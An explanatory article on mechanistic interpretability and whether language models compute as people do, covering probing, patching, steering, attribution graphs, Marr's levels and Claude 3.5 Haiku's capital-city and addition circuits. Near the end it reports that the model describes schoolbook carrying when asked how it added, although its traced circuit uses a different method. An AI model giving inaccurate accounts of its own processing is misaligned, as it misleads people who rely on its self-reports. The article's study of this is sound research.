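# What interpretability research shows about whether language models compute as people do

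## How researchers look inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers design the network and the training procedure, but they don't write the steps the model follows to add two numbers or name a capital city. Those steps form during training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers called parameters, and the model's output does not show them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

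Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied the steps people take to reach an answer. For a handful of tasks, researchers can now compare accounts of those steps with accounts of what a language model does, to see whether the model and people take the same steps or only give the same answers. The comparison can be no better than the account of the model, which researchers build using a small set of tools with quite different strengths.

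In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continues with "Austin". A person who didn't know the answer by heart would go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

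### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training that represents some of what the token can mean.

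One run of the network from the text so far to a prediction of the next token is a forward pass. During the pass each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which travels up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. At the top, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then uses a standard function to turn the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

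The attention output comes from attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the Dallas prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at the last word, "is". That vector starts with no information about Dallas, so attention heads have to bring that information from earlier positions.

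The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream.

Most neurons in a language model do not stand for a single concept, such as Texas. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The explanations fitted the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions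 or learned units in the model's activity that each stand for one recognisable property. They also look for circuits, which are sets of features, heads or neurons whose causal links produce a behaviour.

### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activity. To look for Texas, a researcher could record the residual stream while the model reads several hundred sentences about cities, label each recording "Texas" or "not Texas", and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences left out of the training. Keller and Eisenmann report that Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on true and false statements, using activity from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and reached 94% accuracy on new statements.

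High accuracy proves that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it. A model could represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", because the two are associated, and still reach "Austin" by the direct link from "Dallas". Keller and Eisenmann take the truth result to mean that a wrong answer need not come from an inability to tell true from false. That seems fair as a claim about what the middle layers contain, but the probe doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information.

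### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. The crudest method is ablation, in which they switch off a component, run the prompt again and see what fails. Lindsey and colleagues went a little further and pushed groups of features to negative values. When they did this to the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, the "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital, stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

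Ablation can show that a component matters to an output, but it reveals less about what the component contributes, since damaging a general-purpose part would also spoil the answer. It can also understate a component's role. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on many attention heads at once to change a behaviour. They suspect that when one head stops contributing, another in a later layer compensates.

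Activation patching tests whether activity at some place in a network carries specific information. The researcher records that activity while the model runs one prompt, then inserts it at the same place while the model runs another. If the answer moves towards what the first prompt would have produced, the inserted activity carried the relevant information. Lindsey and colleagues did a version of this with features. They ran the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used the Texas features to reach "Austin", because otherwise replacing them should have left the answer unchanged.

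The measured effect of a patch depends partly on the metric. A researcher can track the difference between two logits, here those of "Austin" and "Sacramento", which is sensitive to small shifts in their relative probability. Another option is to measure how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes that token-level measures miss broader changes in output, so two studies of the same patch can report effects of different sizes.

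In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activity, at a chosen strength, and observes how the output changes. This doesn't require a second run. The Sacramento test was partly steering, since the team also set the strength of the California features by hand. When they injected features for places that are not US states, they sometimes needed a stronger push to change the answer, which they interpreted as a sign that such features fit the circuit less naturally. Steering shows that a direction *can* produce an effect, but a strong enough push may put the network into a state that no ordinary text would, and then the result is weak evidence about normal operation. A direction that researchers can read information from may also fail to change the model's behaviour when they steer with it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a truth-steering method, adapted to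 models' written reasoning, failed to flip the type of behaviour under study.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

All of these tests start from a hypothesis. Researchers have to suspect a Texas step before they can probe for it or swap it out, and for less familiar behaviours the right hypothesis may be hard to find. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, therefore distinguish methods that test hypotheses from methods that generate them. Attribution graphs are a method for generating hypotheses, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

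Researchers first train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It takes the residual stream as input and learns to reproduce what the MLPs would have added, but the training penalises it for using many of its units, called features, at once. As a result, only about a hundred features are active at any token position. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to its own layer and all later ones. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active.

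Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time, on a test set that excluded easy tokens. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors, and they fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, but the two models can still produce it by different mechanisms.

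With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a Texas feature had an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature were 0.5 (both numbers invented), it would contribute 2. A feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions to it passes a threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these effects for one prompt, from the tokens through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. People then group the remaining nodes that have related meanings.

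In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for "capital" feed a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together feed "say Austin". The graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin. So Claude 3.5 Haiku takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut in the same pass.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a detailed hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence for it comes from interventions in the original model, such as the swap that produced Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues explain that, for technical reasons, some of an intervention's effects on other features agree with the graph automatically, and they put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. More general checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence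 of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first. They also found that the replacement and original models respond similarly to a disturbance one layer later but diverge over the layers after that.

### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. They also call them a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. Nobody knows what share of a model's behaviour works in such understandable ways.

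Error nodes cause some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written in scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so researchers can't trace where the refusal began. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed.

The larger gap is that the method does not explain attention. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In one example, the model had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model picked 1945. Kamath and colleagues later closed part of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of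 features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. They found features that mark an option as the correct answer and draw attention to it, and steering those features changed the model's choice. Their method still does not automatically explain why a head does not attend to the other positions.

A graph also records only a single run of the model, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call it an execution trace in their joint review. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores facts about cities in general. Learning that requires comparing many related prompts. Different tools can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied transcoders to GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete a year with a number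 larger than an earlier one. It found sensible features, but partly different machinery from what Hanna and colleagues had found in the neurons, which raises the question of whether one circuit can have several valid descriptions.

### The models behind the evidence

The richest set of traced circuits comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the small model in its family two years ago. Most of the other models studied are smaller still. After Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method public, outside groups could apply it to models whose parameters anyone can download. The joint review lists Gemma-2-2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and Qwen3-4B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that handles both images and text. Researchers use small models partly because the method needs so much storage. According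 to the joint review, storing the activity of a one-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes.

None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a circuit in one of them is weak evidence about a far larger system with different training. Some evidence suggests that similar mechanisms appear across models. Gemma-2-2B, which the joint review calls relatively weak, uses both Texas features and a shortcut to complete a version of the Dallas prompt, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has concepts active in its middle layers that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers suppressed this class of representations, the model still produced fluent text but struggled with more complex reasoning. Silent intermediate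 steps are therefore not limited to small or old models, though these results don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 uses the same circuit for the Dallas prompt.

### When the model writes its reasoning first

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what a single-pass circuit can explain. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process as a loop. If S is the text so far and M is one forward pass, then

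next S = S + the token that M produces from S

Each pass can do only a limited amount of work, and nothing carries over to the next pass except the text. Models store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add one word before each reset.

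If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering "Austin", its attention heads can copy "Texas" from the text when it produces the answer, so it doesn't need to derive Texas from Dallas at that point. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced may therefore play little part in that step, even though the prompt and the answer are the same. Earlier experiments cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning activated different features from direct answering. Dutta and colleagues found that a model followed the written steps and a shortcut in parallel, and that the two paths met in later layers.

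Reading the steps a model writes out also can't replace looking inside it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program uses all the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but the list does not contain the rule, and a different program could have produced the same list. A full account of a model that reasons in writing would have to cover the computation inside each pass and how later passes use the text, but most of the circuits researchers have traced so far cover one pass.

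## What would count as the same algorithm

Two programs can solve the same problem by different rules. The neuroscientist David Marr gave cognitive science a vocabulary for such cases in 1982, when he proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) summarises them. The computational level covers the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that reach the goal. The implementation level covers how physical parts or software carry out those procedures.

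*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells one of Marr's examples, the cash register. At the computational level, a register does arithmetic, so the order in which a cashier rings up the goods doesn't affect the total. Different registers can use different algorithms for this arithmetic. One might store prices as decimal digits and carry from right to left, while another stores them in binary. The same algorithm can also run on different hardware, since gears and electronic chips can both follow the decimal one.

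The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they reach those outputs using the same representations and steps. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, links weak equivalence to the Turing test, in which a judge sees only what a machine and a person write.

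Pylyshyn's strict standard for strong equivalence also required a match in the basic operations that make up the steps, which he called the functional architecture. By this standard, a system that compares two names in a single operation differs from one that compares them letter by letter. He proposed testing whether an operation is basic in people by checking whether their goals or beliefs can alter it. If they can, it isn't part of the fixed architecture. He wanted this independent evidence because a modeller who can adjust both the architecture and the algorithm after seeing the data can fit almost anything. A language model's basic operations are attention and weighted sums, which differ from a brain's, so any comparison with people has to use coarser steps, such as "find the state, then find its capital".

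### A name in a list

Suppose that two systems look up names in a list. The scanner starts at the top and compares each entry with the name it wants until it finds a match. The lookup system calculates a location from the letters of the name and checks only that location. Let each operation take 10 milliseconds (all the numbers in this example are invented). The scanner needs *k* comparisons to reach the name at position *k*, so if every name in a list of *n* is equally likely to be the target,

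average comparisons = (1 + 2 + … + *n*) / *n* = (*n* + 1) / 2

| Names in the list | Scanner, average time | Direct lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 ms | 20 ms |
| 100 | 505 ms | 20 ms |
| 1,000 | 5,005 ms | 20 ms |

Both systems find every name, so they are weakly equivalent, and more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them, but their response times do. However, a third system that compared the target with all the entries at once, while dividing a fixed processing capacity among them, would also slow down as the list grew. A rising response time is therefore good evidence against direct lookup and weaker evidence for scanning one entry at a time.

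### Five tests

Anyone who wanted to show that a person and a machine both scan would need more than matching answers. The example suggests five tests.

Two systems running the same algorithm should compute the same input-output function, including on awkward inputs such as a misspelt name or one that isn't in the list. They should also form the same intermediate representations. The lookup system computes a location number that the scanner never has, so finding such a number inside a system would be evidence for lookup. Finally, the steps should come in the same order. A scanner that starts at the bottom of the list forms the same representations as one that starts at the top and takes the same time on average, but visits the entries in reverse.

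Errors and the number of steps required should follow the same pattern. A careless scanner will stop at "Jon Smith" if that entry comes before "John Smith", whereas a lookup system will confuse names that produce the same location, even if they look different. Damaging or altering the systems should also have the same effects. If entry 40 in a list of 100 is blocked, the scanner can't reach that name or the 60 below it, but the lookup system loses only that name. Changing the location number partway through a lookup would send the system to the wrong entry, much as replacing Texas features with California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento".

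| Test | Data from a model | Data from people |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Answers to many prompts, including unusual ones | Answers to the same items |
| Intermediate representations | Probes and features, plus patching to show that the model uses them | Brain recordings, similarity judgements |
| Order of steps | Layers where each representation appears, and the causal links between them | Brain recordings with fine timing, eye movements |
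| Errors and costs | Error rates for each kind of item, substitutes for response time | Error rates, response times |
| Damage or intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | Brain injury, brain stimulation, a second task that interferes |

Researchers have different kinds of evidence about language models and people. They can read every number inside an open model and intervene on it as often as they like, but a single forward pass gives them no useful response times. Psychologists have measured people's response times for more than a century, but can seldom intervene on one representation in a living person.

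Even comparing inputs and outputs requires care. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, discuss Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test that Webb and colleagues turned into grids of digits so that a language model could read them. The translation arguably keeps the relations that make the puzzles hard. If it didn't, matching scores would be weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

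Error patterns can show a difference between algorithms that overall accuracy does not. Ku and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Someone counting one letter at a time has no reason to find 29 so much harder. The model probably does because "30" is more common in text than "29", and its training to predict text affects its answers even when word frequency should be irrelevant. Newer models may well do better on this task, but their errors can be examined in the same way.

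A matching error pattern is harder to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human mistakes without the processes that cause them in people.

### Why response time has no simple counterpart

Psychologists often use response times to infer how many steps a mental process takes. In a classic finding that Ku and colleagues describe, people respond faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". The usual explanation is that people link canaries directly to singing but reach flying in two steps, from canary to bird and then from bird to flying.

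Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas to Texas to Austin also has one more step than naming the capital of Texas directly, but the step adds no time. A forward pass goes through every layer however hard the question is, so prompts of the same length take the same amount of computation. If the steps don't fit into the available layers, the model gets the answer wrong instead of taking longer. Ku and colleagues describe something similar in models that handle images. These models easily find a target that stands out by one feature, but when only a combination of features defines the target, they become less accurate as the number of other objects grows. People doing the same search mainly slow down. Comparing the two means comparing the models' accuracy with people's response times, which requires an assumption about how those measures correspond.

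Shah and colleagues call such an assumption a linking hypothesis. The most common one for reading uses surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the text before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. The hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. It has predicted many graded effects in reading. But Shah and colleagues note that larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better, and that estimates from a model's middle layers sometimes fit human data better than those from its last layer.

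*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that, without independent evidence of what people expect, a theorist can explain any pattern of reading difficulty by assuming expectations that match it. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out that researchers who choose a language model because it fits human data have already chosen an algorithm, even if they claim only to describe the problem that readers solve. Both objections apply to comparisons between language models and people. A good fit between surprisal and reading time shows that some words are both hard for people and improbable for the model. It does not show that people and the model process those words by the same steps.

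Written reasoning gives models something like a variable response time again, since a model can write more tokens, and so run more passes, on a harder problem. Several groups have proposed using the length of the reasoning to measure effort. Shah and colleagues warn that the length may reflect style or instructions, and that researchers can sometimes read the answer from the model's activity before the reasoning begins. In that case, the extra tokens come after the work the researcher wants to time.

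### Whether the levels apply to a neural network

Ku and colleagues think that Marr's levels carry over well to language models. They start from the training objective at the computational level, use experiments borrowed from psychology at the algorithmic level, and study neurons and circuits at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see a difficulty with the algorithmic level. Without some method of interpretation, a researcher can only say that the model's vectors are its representations and the forward pass is its algorithm. That description fits every task the model performs, so it doesn't explain how the model does any particular one. They therefore distinguish between studying what a model represents and studying the operations it performs on those representations, and they count circuits as evidence about the operations.

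So Ku and colleagues would place a circuit at the implementation level, while Davies and Khakzar would place the same circuit at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between the two. One can describe an adding machine's carrying rule without mentioning its gears, but the rule a network follows may have no simple description apart from its weights. McClelland and others who favour neural networks as models of the mind have argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation either. Where they are right, there is no clear answer to whether people and language models share an algorithm.

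The blur is less damaging if researchers state the level of detail at which they are making a comparison. Hamrick and Mohamed show that the levels can apply both to a whole system and to one of its parts. The visual network inside a game-playing program is an implementation detail of the program, but it also has a goal and an algorithm of its own. Similarly, "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a claim about three representations and their order, and it can be true even if nobody can describe the underlying attention heads as neatly.

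Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models can inform the study of human language, and the journal published commentaries on their article. Their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), quotes the computational linguist Philip Resnik, who doubts that models are useful as accounts of human cognition at any of Marr's levels. The implementations plainly differ. Similar behaviour at the computational level is not enough for Resnik, because someone would still have to connect it to a biologically plausible account of what the brain does in real time. He also sees no reason to expect the algorithms to match. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms inside them. Different mechanisms can achieve the same result, as when sharks catch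 prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

The difference in hardware is the weakest of these objections. Different physical systems can carry out the same function, as gears and chips do in cash registers, which philosophers call multiple realizability. A silicon model could therefore share an algorithm with a brain. But the principle also allows two systems to do the same task by different algorithms, which is why Shah and colleagues warn that matching behaviour can make two systems seem more alike than they are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that behaviour neural networks can reproduce is weak evidence that people use symbolic algorithms.

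The two sides disagree about how many good algorithms there are for solving a hard problem. According to the contravariance principle, a harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed, so systems that master it should end up alike. Resnik doubts that this holds for language, which he thinks breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions, and they cite evidence that people process the subproblems together. They also compare language models to a shark with an easily probed brain, from which dolphin scientists would learn a great deal. That is a good argument for studying language models, but it would be just as good if the models worked nothing like people. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may not happen even if it is possible in theory. Nair and Phillips, two other commentators, accept that models help to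 predict which sentences people find difficult, but distinguish this from explaining the mental computation at each step of understanding a sentence.

### From similar representations to a shared algorithm

Some researchers expect convergence because different networks seem to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text. If networks trained on such different data develop similar representations, brains might develop them too.

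The evidence for convergence is weaker than it first looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise common similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those that arise by chance when the pairing between the two networks' data is scrambled. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "cello" next to "violin" but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation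 in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that the hypothesis doesn't explain what makes an internal state *represent* one thing rather than something correlated with it.

Even perfect agreement between two systems' representations would not show that they use the same algorithm, since the scanner and the lookup system can store exactly the same list. It also would not show that the representations have the same origin. When researchers asked GPT-4 to judge how similar pairs of colours are, its answers reproduced much of the colour wheel that human judgements produce, although GPT-4 learned largely from text and people build the wheel from what they see.

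Under tighter conditions, representations can help identify an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built small networks to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six procedures and made 100 variants of each. Four of the procedures sort the list and compare the result with 1 to 10, and the other two count to detect duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

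To compare two networks, they make a variant of each that keeps its procedure and changes other parts. They then check whether each network's representations are closer to its own variant or to the other network. If *s* is the number of times that the variant wins over *n* rounds of two comparisons,

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the two networks use the same procedure, each variant should win about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If the variants always win, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

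Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although two Pythia models came close to GPT-2 models for reasons Sun and Toneva couldn't explain. So two language models that complete the same sentence may do it differently. The method can't yet show whether a model and a person use the same algorithm, because nobody can make a hundred variants of a person's brain that keep one procedure and change everything else.

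Researchers who compare models with brains usually rely on prediction instead. They give a model and a group of volunteers the same sentences, fit a weighted sum of the model's activity to the brain signals, and test it on new sentences. This method resembles probing and has the same weakness. A good fit shows that the model's activity contains information that varies with the brain's, but this could be because both track the topic of the sentence or how predictable each word is.

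Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It outperformed traditional cognitive models on new participants, and training also brought its internal activity closer to human brain scans. Critics then found that it sometimes predicted choices accurately from patterns in earlier choices, without any of the task information a person would need to do the task. Serre and Pavlick also describe models that learned to predict simulated orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. Predicting brain activity is therefore a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but without interventions on the model it is weak evidence that one exists.

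### From one good circuit to the true one

A comparison with people also depends on having the right account of the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that the field's own standards do not guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network. This problem, called non-identifiability, may be why Goodfire, using transcoders, found partly different machinery in GPT-2 Small from what earlier researchers had found.

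Different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Suppose a circuit switches on when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is present. It might check that at least one is present and then check that they are not both present. Or it might check for A without B, check for B without A, and switch on if either check succeeds. The two procedures agree in all four possible cases. A network with many units may contain activity that fits both, and a researcher who looks for only one of them will probably find it.

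Whether a network appears to match an algorithm can depend on the method researchers choose. Sun and Toneva discuss work by Sutter and colleagues, who show that if researchers may use any mapping between a network and an algorithm, then under mild assumptions almost any algorithm will fit. Restricting the mappings, for instance to linear ones, rules out many of these false matches but requires an assumption about how networks store information. An explanation also doesn't have to take the form of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites earlier studies that described networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sentence.

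Futrell and Mahowald expect that researchers will have to accept that which algorithm a network really uses is a matter of degree. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that predicts and explains behaviour without matching any single part of the system. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though few have a particular brain state devoted to that belief. It seems reasonable to treat a circuit as a real pattern too, provided that the description predicts something new, such as what will happen when researchers intervene on the network.

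The answer also depends on which features of a circuit have to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several candidates, including a component's function, its position, when it develops in training and how it interacts with other components. He tested some of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of different sizes and random seeds. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably. If position varies between models with the same design and training data, it can't be required for a match with people. Function and interaction are more suitable criteria because researchers can describe them without reference to layers or brain regions.

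An intervention such as the Texas swap can rule out some explanations despite non-identifiability. Shah and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, in which rival explanations predict different results, as well as comparisons across several models and altered versions of each. In the list example, jamming a single entry would distinguish the scanner from the lookup system, which a thousand more correct answers would not do.

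## Adding numbers in models and in people

Most adults can add 36 and 59 in their heads, and small language models can do it in a single forward pass. People have several methods for such sums, and researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To learn what each feature responds to, they also ran 10,000 prompts of this form, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths.

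When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6+9" feature, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Late in the forward pass, the model combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to produce 95.

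The 6+9 feature works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs such entries because no single feature can go straight from two digits to their total. If *u* is the contribution of the first digit to a feature and *v* that of the second, then

[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each digit and switches on when the combined contribution passes a threshold. To detect a total of 5, it must switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same digits in the same positions, so their contributions add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must pass the threshold too. The model avoids this error by first recognising the particular pair of digits and then grouping the pairs whose sums end in the same digit.

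The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but it doesn't have to be accurate. If the answer ends in 5, the only candidates nearby are 85, 95 and 105. Suppose the model picks the one closest to its estimate:

| Rough estimate | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Distance to 105 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 99 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 89 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 85 |
| 101 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 105 |

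Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, so the rough path can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction. Beyond that, the answer is wrong by exactly 10. This is a simplification, because the model's features raise or lower the scores of many possible answers at once rather than measuring distances.

Interventions support the division into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the units path collapsed, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The match may be a coincidence, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

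A model that answers 85 to 36 + 59 could have combined the correct last digit, 5, with a rough estimate of 89. A person gets the same answer by forgetting to carry the 1. One wrong answer isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but a set of errors could be. For example, an answer of 75 to 32 + 53 could come from a rough estimate that is 6 too low, but not from a forgotten carry, because that sum has none. A rough estimate that is too high could also produce an answer that is 10 too large, which forgetting a carry never does. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the schoolbook carry when asked how it got 95, but the graph for that answer has the same two paths, one for the rough estimate and one for the last digit, and no carrying step.

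### Addition outside arithmetic problems

The 6+9 feature is also active in text with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6. The model predicted that the new period would end at minute 45. They also found the feature in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995, so a model that has learned when the journal began can get the date of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6+9 features with features for 9+9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps produce the date, though the researchers don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

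The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", its features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting 9, but features that respond to the type of expression lead it to use the 9 to reach 27.

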